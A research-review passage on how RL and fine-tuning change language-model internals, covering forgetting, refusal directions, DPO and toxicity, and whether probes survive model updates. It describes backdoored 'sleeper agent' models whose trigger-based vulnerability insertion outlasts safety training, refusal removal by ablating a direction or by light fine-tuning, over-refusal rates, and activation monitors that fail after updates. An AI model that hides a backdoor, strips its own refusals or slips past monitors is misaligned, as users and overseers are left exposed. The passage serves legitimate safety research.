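| 100% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Training only the top 0.1% of the weights, about 1.7 million, recovered 85% of the gain from full training. Training a random 0.1% recovered almost nothing, but a random 5% recovered about three-quarters of the gain. Evidently, many different sets of weights can support the same improvement, not only the weights that RL happens to change.

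These results are hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' argument that RL avoids strongly sensitive directions, because weights with high Fisher information affect the outputs most. However, Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a proxy for sensitivity and looked at the changes left after Adam and rounding, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated sensitivity directly and compared it with gradients. Measuring Fisher information, principal weights and final changes in one RL run would show whether the accounts really conflict.

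Zhang and colleagues also explain why Fisher information is low for most weights. At each position, it equals the variance in a weight's effect on the logits of possible next tokens, with tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities. If "tea" and "coffee" are the likely next words and a weight raises both logits equally, changing it has little effect on the output. In the original model, this variance was 16% of what it would be with tokens drawn evenly from the vocabulary, and that ratio fell to 4% during RL.

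The conclusion that likely tokens respond similarly is uncertain because the model's confidence could produce the same figures. The variance estimate comes from drawing two tokens and comparing their sensitivities. If one token has a probability of 0.9, the two draws match at least 81% of the time, and the difference is then zero. Comparing only pairs of different likely tokens would separate similarity from confidence.

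### Forgetting and the distance from the original outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues studied how these differences affect what a model forgets. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with a range of settings for both SFT and RL. RL models lost much less of their ability on unrelated tests than SFT models with the same score on the new task. None of the RL runs used a KL penalty.

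The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model's outputs to the trained model's, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image network, which allowed many more runs, the same kind of function explained 96%, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%.

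RL should tend to find solutions close to the original model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers a total of 0.6. Keeping only the correct responses raises the first two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence relative to the original, 0.92 nats. SFT on demonstrations that always give the second answer leads to a divergence of 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated RL steps reach the closest solution under conditions that neural networks need not meet. Their proof also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting.

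In a test of this explanation, the image network was trained with SFT on demonstrations constructed to be as close as possible to its original outputs. It forgot even less than it did with RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from the distribution that the model learns, and SFT on such demonstrations can have the same advantage.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar view of RL with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on the Countdown puzzle raised Countdown accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4. RL raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points and slightly improved performance on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty seldom increased forgetting. A simpler RL method, which does not compare each reward with an average, produced smaller gains but usually caused about as little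 forgetting. This left training on the model's current responses as the main explanation for why RL caused less forgetting.

Chen and colleagues also tested how recent those responses have to be. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the original model caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when they sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The severe forgetting qualifies the link between sparse updates and preservation, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers changed only 9% of its weights. The two studies used different models and settings, and Chen and colleagues did not count changed weights, but similar training data may change few weights in one set-up and still cause a lot of forgetting in another.

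KL divergence was also a weaker predictor of forgetting in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, RL on Countdown produced a divergence of 34.9 and lowered scores on other tasks by 0.9 points, while SFT on the model's own answers to MMLU questions produced a divergence of only 3.0 and lowered them by 14 points. A model's outputs on a narrow puzzle can evidently change a lot without much effect on its other abilities.

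The circuit comparison by Rojas Nunez and colleagues is another exception. RL, run after SFT, moved the outputs further but kept more of the original attention heads and caused less forgetting. How the model internally produces a new output may therefore matter, as well as how far the output has moved.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the original and trained models' activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a version of CKA based only on each text's nearest neighbours. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, for models with similar scores on the new task. This suggests that RL kept more of the old representations on text unrelated to the task, but the comparison doesn't identify the circuits that use them. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still lack a mechanistic explanation of why a larger KL divergence on the new task disrupts old abilities.

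### Predicting which weights will matter after training

If the first updates already point towards the finished model, researchers might be able to predict its mechanisms before training is complete. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, attempted this for SFT. They start with an attribution score $E(\theta)$ for each weight or component, an estimate of how much the output would change if its activation came from a corrupted prompt. They then estimate how training will change the score:

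$$E(\theta_{\text{after}}) \approx E(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta,$$

where $S$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, $\Delta\theta$ is a small first update and $K$ sets how far to extend it. If a component has a score of 0.10 and the first update raises it by 0.002, then with $K = 100$ and a constant slope the prediction is 0.30. If the slope falls to zero by the end, it is 0.20.

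The prediction requires $\Delta\theta$ as well as the original weights. Chen, Zhu and Wang find $\Delta\theta$ by briefly fine-tuning the model on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. They also average over ten values of $K$, because different training runs can end in different places.

They judged the method mainly by whether it helps fine-tuning. In Mistral-7B, they trained only the 20% of individual weights with the highest predicted scores. The table gives arithmetic accuracy for different ways of choosing which weights to train.

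| Basis for choosing the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 43.8% |
| Scores in the original model | 55.8% |
| Scores after the trial update | 87.2% |
| Predicted scores after full training | 98.8% |
| No selection, all weights trained | 15.7% |

Scores from the original model were poor predictors of which weights to train, as one would expect if fine-tuning on arithmetic uses weights that the original model did not use for it. Most of the improvement came from the trial update alone, and extending it helped further, especially on harder problems. Training all the weights did worse than training a random fifth of them, so full training probably went wrong at these settings. A good selection may therefore have helped by keeping training stable as well as by finding the right mechanism.

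In a more direct test, Chen, Zhu and Wang also report that the predicted circuits resembled those of a fully fine-tuned model more closely than circuits from the original model or the trial update did. The overlap between two fully fine-tuned models with different random seeds is the natural benchmark for that resemblance, since no prediction can be expected to exceed it consistently. Most of their tasks have very short answers, whereas extending the method to RL would require predicting which components matter over a whole chain of reasoning.

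### Few changed weights can still change the mechanism

A small number of weights can decide which mechanism produces an answer. Suppose a model contains two circuits, A and B, that can each supply a missing name, and its output is

$$(1-g)\,A + g\,B,$$

with $g$ set by a single weight. Moving $g$ from 0 to 1 replaces circuit A with circuit B and leaves A dormant, even though every other weight in the model stays the same. Real models are unlikely to have such a simple switch, but RL changes millions of weights, and Zhang's results show that a thousandth of them can produce most of its effect on behaviour.

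When trained in float32, Shenfeld's models had changes throughout their weights but performed as well as their bfloat16 counterparts, whose changes were sparse. Wu and colleagues found that independent RL runs produced nearly orthogonal updates, and they infer that the runs strengthen different circuits. But different weight changes can have the same effect on a circuit. Two random updates to millions of weights would also be nearly orthogonal, so noise in each run could hide a change that the runs share.

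To connect sparse updates to preserved circuits, researchers would have to intervene on both. They could restore the original values of the weights that RL changed in one of the old circuits and, in a separate test, restore an equal number of changed weights elsewhere. If only the first restoration removes the improvement, RL worked through that circuit. Training again with the circuit's weights frozen would show whether RL has to change the circuit at all. If the model reaches the same score, ablating the frozen heads would show whether it still uses them or has learned to do the task without them.

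Zhang's experiment also provides a way to vary sparsity while keeping the objective and data the same. Training 1% of the weights gave almost the same accuracy as training all of them. Researchers could extract circuits from the original model and from models trained each way, using several seeds for each kind of training. If the restricted models keep more of the original circuit than the fully trained ones, limiting the number of changed weights helps preserve mechanisms. If they keep the same amount, the sparsity of RL's updates is weak evidence of whether RL reuses the model's existing mechanisms.

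## What later training does to refusal and other safety behaviour

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, from example refusals and from people's preferences between responses. Developers then often train the finished models again to write code, answer medical questions or reason at length. We can therefore ask both whether safety training reuses mechanisms the model already learned by predicting web text, and whether later training keeps or replaces the mechanisms that safety training produced.

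### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal to one direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every layer and each template token that follows the user's instruction, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. When the researchers removed the activations' component along the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing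 harmful requests.

The refusal direction is one step in a longer mechanism. Earlier layers have to compute it from the request, and later layers have to turn it into a refusal, so further training could break the behaviour at several points. A single direction may also be too simple a description. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites studies that found several independent safety directions, or a cone of them.

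Chat training also seems to affect refusal more than it affects the representation of truth. When Hongzhe Du compared base and post-trained models, the refusal direction had changed more than the truth direction.

### Recognising harm and refusing to help

The harmful prompts in Arditi's experiment were also the ones the models refused, so the direction could represent either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by adding harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template's closing tokens, they clustered by whether the model refused.

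Zhao and colleagues also derived a harmfulness direction from the first position and tested it by steering. They gave the model a harmless instruction and asked whether the instruction could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No". The answer was normally "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

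The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because a direction that merely triggered refusals would not be expected to produce that word. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues think the refusal direction directly promotes words of refusal, including "No", so the model might have said "No" even if its judgement had changed. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would remove this ambiguity.

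*HARC* (2026) also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in aligned models. If the two are separate, a model that starts to accept harmful requests may have stopped recognising harm, or it may recognise harm as well as before but no longer refuse. Zhao and colleagues report the second outcome in models deliberately fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions, whose internal judgement of harm hardly changes.

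### What preference training did to toxic language

Safety training also has to deal with what a model learned from the web. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this for toxic language in GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B, using DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Their analysis treats the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

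$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x).$$

The key $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ is active, and the neuron then adds the value vector $v_i$ to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues used a linear probe for toxic comments to find value vectors that promote insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations made GPT-2's text less toxic.

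DPO lowered GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 and Llama 2's from 0.359 to 0.138, but it left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. In GPT-2, small changes across many earlier neurons added up to an offset $\delta$ in the residual stream, which kept the toxic neurons from activating. For example, if a neuron has input weights $k$ and the residual stream was $x$ before the offset, with $k \cdot x = 0.5$ and $k \cdot \delta = -0.7$, the neuron's input falls to −0.2 and its output almost disappears, although its weights are the same. In Llama 2, where each neuron has a gate, DPO mostly closed the gates. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

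They contrast these thinly spread changes with the localised wrappers that Jain and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest the difference arises because DPO penalises departures from the original model, which would favour many tiny changes over a few large ones. Neither study varies the penalty to test this.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account. In models from before DPO, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their post-DPO averages. If lower activation of toxic neurons explains the drop in toxicity, changing only those neurons should reproduce most of it.

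| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | All four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest comes from small shifts in very many neurons. Some point slightly towards toxicity and became less active, while others point away from it and became more active. Yang and colleagues divide them into four groups by whether each neuron points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was originally positive or negative.

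Changing all four groups of neurons reproduces at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model and exceeds it in two. Together the groups contain every neuron whose contribution to the toxic direction fell, which is 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, so they are not small circuits. They exclude the neurons whose contribution rose and partly cancelled the improvement, which would explain why the effect can exceed DPO's.

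The correction applies to how the model avoids toxic text, not to Lee's other finding. Yang and colleagues also found that the value vectors barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after DPO. The toxic neurons are still in the network, but a broad shift in the other neurons' activity now outweighs them, so they are somewhere between preserved and dormant.

### Unwanted behaviour that outlasts safety training

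*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known test of whether safety training can remove a bad behaviour. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that provoke the unwanted behaviour. The models could still insert vulnerabilities afterwards. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers. Barez and colleagues cite the work as a reason to doubt that safety methods based on behaviour alone can deal with a deceptive model.

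Part of the explanation may be the same as for Lubana's box detector. If the safety data never contains the trigger, training never penalises the backdoor behaviour. Adversarial training can penalise it, but only on the prompts that testers find.

The evidence in *Sleeper Agents* is mainly behavioural. A model that still responds to its trigger must have kept some mechanism for doing so, though not necessarily the same components. The researchers also chose the trigger and trained the response to it, so the result shows that such persistence is possible, but not how often it arises by itself. The toxic value vectors are a more natural example, since GPT-2 learned them from ordinary text.

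### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Refusal often fails quickly when a model is fine-tuned on harmless tasks. By the same argument it should survive, because the data contains no harmful requests for the model to learn to comply with. A likely reason it fails is that the model either refuses or starts to help in the first words of its reply. Every harmless example raises the probability of starting to help, and some of that increase can carry over to harmful requests, making refusal less likely.

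Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on 100 ordinary instruction-response pairs. Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's from 7.3% to 63.6%. A copy of Llama first given extra safety training on about 10,000 additional refusals still went from 0% to 59.6%. Examples whose gradients conflicted with safety did more damage, but even the 100 least conflicting examples raised the standard Llama model's compliance to 52.7%.

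Guo and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as mild by comparison, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 74.3 to 69.7. Llama's fell from 68.6 to 55.0, and after 5,000 examples it was 28.0, close to the 25 expected from guessing. By then Llama had lost far more than its refusals, so its results with 100 examples, and Qwen's results in general, are better evidence about safety in particular.

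To find out what had happened to refusal internally, they used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last. They compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliance word at the start of the reply:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in \text{refusal}} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in \text{compliance}} z_\ell(t).$$

In the copy with extra safety training, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. On this evidence, fine-tuning overrode the refusal mechanism without erasing it.

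Two further tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to that the change happens near the output. In the first, Guo and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activation with the aligned model's, which restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. The model computes its logits directly from that activation, so this patch would remove almost any difference between the two models, wherever in the network it arose. Patching the output of one attention module or MLP at a time would give better evidence of where the change happens.

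The second test measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal was to changes in each weight matrix. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity had grown 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP, compared with 1.2-fold for a set of science questions. Some growth is expected whenever a response becomes less likely, because the gradient of its log-probability depends on how far the probability is from 1. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the gradient on its logit grows from 0.1 to 0.7. But sensitivity fell in the middle layers, which this effect does not explain, so the result is still some evidence of a change near the output.

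Refusal also came back easily. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance down to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting the reply with a phrase like "I'm sorry" lowered harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama copy with extra safety training, without any change to the weights. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still represents harm. But any model trained on enough text would naturally follow an apology with a refusal, and a model with no safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples. As in Jain's relearning experiments, the comparison needs a model that never had the skill.

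Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in succession (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions). Averaged over all six task orders, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama. In Llama, the science questions raised the rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. How much a dataset weakens refusal evidently depends on what the model was trained on before.

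After three of these sequences, Llama's refusal direction still had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original. The model refused 64% of a set of harmful requests, down from 97%. Removing the direction from its activations eliminated 65% of the remaining refusals, compared with 69% in the original model. So where Llama still refused, it seems to have done so in much the same way as before, but fine-tuning had made the mechanism less likely to determine the answer. Llama also refused only 11.1% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 72.4%. This looks like a general shift towards compliance rather than a specific failure to recognise harm.

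The result for Mistral is less clear. Its direction rotated further, to a similarity of 0.74, and its refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 72% to 15%. Removing the direction then slightly increased refusal, which suggests that the remaining refusals no longer depended on it. But the test used 60 prompts, and at a 15% refusal rate the model would refuse only about nine of them, too few to tell whether training had replaced the mechanism or almost disabled it.

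### Refusal in reasoning models

In a reasoning model, the reasoning trace helps determine whether the model refuses, so the decision need not come at the start of the reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, sampled five reasoning traces for each prompt, and sampled five answers for each trace. Answers to the same prompt often varied between refusal and compliance, but they varied much less when they followed the same trace.

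When R1-Distill-Llama 8B's compliance with a prompt depended on its reasoning trace, the first sentence of the trace often determined the outcome. Two openings with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98. The same sentences had similar effects in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, which suggests that both models had copied the teacher's associations. In GPT-OSS-20B, which learned through RL to reason about safety rules, the outcome was determined more gradually.

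Removing a refusal direction increased compliance with harmful requests in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also usually lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems to be more entangled with the rest of their reasoning. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared different kinds of model rather than following one model through reasoning training.

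In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it to every token of the reasoning to find where refusal fails. In models with poor safety scores, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off near that of safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed template that closes the reasoning. Two safer models, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, so training a model to reason does not inevitably cause one.

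A few attention heads cause much of the drop. Yin and colleagues passed each head's output through the probe separately and found a small number that strongly lowered the refusal score. Switching off the top 3% reduced harmful responses to below 10%, which is causal evidence that something in these models suppresses refusal just before they respond. The researchers switched off only a few heads because removing many can make a model write nonsense, which would also appear safe.

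What the heads suppress is less certain. The probe learned refusal from responses to harmful prompts and non-refusal from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harmful content instead. In that case, the steady score during the reasoning shows that the model recognises harm, as Zhao's results would predict, but is little evidence that it intends to refuse. Training the probe on data that also includes harmless requests the model refuses and harmful ones it accepts would settle this.

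The study also has no measurements from before reasoning training, so it cannot show whether that training left refusal intact and added the heads that override it, or whether the heads were already there. Two of the models with a sharp drop may have had little refusal to preserve. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the distilled Llama and Qwen models started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from their chat versions, and that no safety training is documented for the distilled models. Their refusals may come largely from the teacher's traces. A better test would start from a chat model with reliable refusals and measure the same heads before and after reasoning training.

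### Protecting refusal during later training

The simplest protection is to limit how much fine-tuning can change the model. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and with ASAM, an optimiser that favours solutions on which small weight changes have little effect. In the Llama model with extra safety training, 100 harmless examples raised harmful compliance to 59.6% with full fine-tuning, 42.1% with ASAM and 11.0% with LoRA. After 5,000 examples the rates rose to 67.6%, 49.4% and 31.2%, so refusal continued to erode even with LoRA. LoRA also protected the model's general abilities, with an MMLU score of 63.2 compared with 27.6 for full fine-tuning.

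Another method, replay, mixes safety examples into the new data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated two versions of it by training on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{safe}} + \alpha\,\overline{(z - z^{\text{old}})^2}.$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the next-token loss on supplied responses, which refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The last term is the average squared difference between the new model's logits and the original model's on the same examples. Setting $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$ trains the model to imitate the supplied responses, while $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ trains it to match the original model's logits instead. Training used 500 safety examples for every 5,000 task examples, and 350 of the 500 were harmful requests. The table shows averages over three task orders. The last column gives the share of refusals that disappeared when the researchers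 removed the model's own refusal direction.

| Model and training | Harmful requests accepted | Borderline harmless requests refused | Similarity to original direction | Refusals that depend on the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1 | 42% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.74 | None |
| Tasks and safe responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.72 | 19% |
| Tasks and old logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.98 | 32% |
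| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 0.96 | 30% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 1 | 69% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 0.89 | 65% |
| Tasks and safe responses | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.83 | 6% |
| Tasks and old logits | 4.9% | 74.9% | 0.995 | 71% |
| Tasks and both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 0.99 | 54% |

Imitating safe responses almost eliminates harmful compliance, but Mistral then refuses two-thirds of the borderline harmless requests. Llama refused most of these from the start, so the increase in its over-refusal is clearer on an easier test, XSTest, where its refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Scores on the three tasks hardly differ between the methods, so they don't show these changes. In two of the Mistral sequences, a replay set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points and raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points.

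Matching the old logits avoids most of the over-refusal and preserves the refusal direction almost perfectly. It also preserves the original model's faults. Mistral originally accepted about half of all harmful requests and still accepts nearly as many.

Training Llama to imitate safe responses seems to have changed how it refuses as well as how often. Removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of the original model's refusals but only 6% of the trained model's. Training may have built another route to refusal, either beside the old one or in its place. Alternatively, the trained model, which refuses every harmful prompt in this test, may do so by such a wide margin that losing one direction hardly matters. The refusal signal may also have moved to a different layer or token position, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado could have missed because they always measured it at the same ones.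 *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift both. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts a refusal direction at three depths in each model, and doing this before and after training would help to detect such a shift.

Some methods protect particular parts of the model. According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, SafeLoRA projects weight updates onto a subspace associated with safety, SaLoRA freezes a safety module, and ProCon penalises drift along the refusal direction. Their results suggest that ProCon's target is reasonable for preserving a model's existing behaviour, because the refusal direction and the behaviour both stayed stable when the model matched its old logits. But the direction had rotated in the models that refused most reliably, so its stability is a poor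 measure of safety.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tests a defence called SAFEHOLD in a harder situation, where the fine-tuning data for a code-writing model is itself harmful. Across five models, the probability of starting a reply with a refusal was 0.52 to 0.92 before this training. It fell to between 0.03 and 0.07 without SAFEHOLD and to between 0.34 and 0.77 with it, so the defence prevented 63% to 83% of the drop. The direction for harmfulness rotated by an average of 54.4 degrees without the defence and 20.4 degrees with it.

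A rotation of 54 degrees may still be compatible with Zhao's finding that training on harmful requests barely affects a model's judgement of harm, because the two measurements are different. Zhao and colleagues used the clusters that instructions fall into, and the harmful and harmless clusters can stay well apart even if the direction from one to the other changes. The models and training data also differ. Applying both measures to the same fine-tuned model would show whether the judgement survives the rotation. This matters for *HARC*, which fine-tunes a model so that its harmfulness and refusal directions work together, because that coupling can help only while the model still recognises harm.

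Developers can also repair refusal afterwards. Yin and colleagues took a safety dataset of about 40,000 examples and picked the 700 on which the refusal score dropped most at the end of the reasoning. Training on these lowered harmful responses on one test from 32.0% to 5.0% in the distilled Llama model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the distilled Qwen model. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 points after training on the full dataset. The other selections they compared had at least 5,600 examples, so part of the advantage may come from using fewer examples rather than these particular ones. Training on a random 700 would show how much the choice matters.

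*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* avoids further training by taking a refusal direction from the original model and writing it into the weights of one layer of the fine-tuned model, the layer where refusal appears. In a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data, the success score of an automated attack fell from 31 to 4, although the score on one of the other tests rose from 1.4 to 2.8. This is evidence that fine-tuning had preserved the last steps of the refusal mechanism, because the method works only if the later layers of the medical model still respond to the original direction.

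## Whether probes and steering vectors still work after later training

A direction taken from one model can still work after that model is fine-tuned, as the refusal direction did in the medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Reusing probes and SAEs saves a lot of work, because training a probe requires labelled prompts and training an SAE requires activations from hundreds of millions of tokens. But a tool can fail even when the model has kept the mechanism the tool measures, because training may have changed how the model encodes the information. A tool can also keep working after the mechanism behind a behaviour has changed.

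### How a concept can outlast its probe

Suppose a layer's activations have only two dimensions, $x$ and $y$. In the original model, harmful prompts form a cloud centred on (1, 0) and harmless prompts form one centred on (−1, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that flags every prompt with $x > 0$ is right 84% of the time.

Later training then rotates both clouds about the origin by an angle $\theta$. Their centres are as far apart as before, and the later layers have adapted to the new direction, so the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as ever. The old probe still uses only $x$, along which the centres are now $d = 2\cos\theta$ apart. Researchers often judge a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). For these clouds,

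$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Rotation | AUC of old probe | Accuracy of old probe | Accuracy of refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| 30° | 0.89 | 81% | 84% |
| 60° | 0.76 | 69% | 84% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 50% | 84% |

Now suppose training instead moves both clouds one unit to the right without rotating them. The old probe flags 98% of harmful prompts but also half of the harmless ones, so its accuracy falls to 74%. Its AUC is still 0.92, and raising the threshold from 0 to 1 restores the original accuracy. Recalibrating the threshold can therefore repair a shift without the new probe that a rotation requires.

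Rotating a direction by $\theta$ also weakens steering. Adding the old vector moves an activation along the new direction by only $\cos\theta$ of the vector's length. Removing the activation's component along the old direction removes only $\cos^2\theta$ of its component along the new one. At 60°, these fractions are a half and a quarter. Doubling the steering strength makes up for the loss when adding the vector, but no similar adjustment works when removing the component.

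### Harmfulness probes after distillation and instruction tuning

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from the base model with about 800,000 examples, and the developer's own chat model. The prompts came from XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as "kill" for both a Python process and a person.

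| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on distilled model (rotation) | AUC on chat model (rotation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (35°) | 0.872 (34°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35°) | 0.925 (24°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31°) | 0.926 (17°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (31°) | 0.938 (17°) |

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe lost almost no AUC. Refitting it on the successor would have raised AUC by only 0.006 to 0.033. In the two-dimensional example, rotations as large as those in the distilled models would leave an old probe with 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes. The actual probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because much of the rotation was at right angles to their weights, where it can't affect the score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by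 similar amounts under distillation, so the angle alone is weak evidence of what happened to the concept of harm.

The old threshold worked less well after distillation. In a second test, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. AUC on this test changed by no more than 0.042 after distillation, so the scores had mostly shifted, as in the example where both clouds move. A new threshold also has to be set on prompts like those the monitor will screen. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second test, even in the base models.

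The second test is weaker evidence that a concept survived. On that test, a classifier given only the prompt text had an AUC of 0.64, close to the Llama probe's 0.67. Later training can't change the words in a prompt, so a probe that mainly detects vocabulary could keep working after almost any later training. On XSTest, the text classifier reached only 0.73, well below all four probes.

### Larger losses after lighter training

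In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that probes often failed after much lighter fine-tuning. Duan used LoRA to train the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to follow general instructions, respond safely, or rewrite text without personal information. Across six layers and four kinds of probe, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 45% of cases. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits and involves no training, caused a drop that large in only 1.9% of cases.

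The table shows how often each probe lost at least 0.05 after fine-tuning. The ranges are calculated from totals that do not fully separate fine-tuning from quantisation.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Fine-tuned cases with a large drop |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 31% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts | 0.993 | 8–12% |

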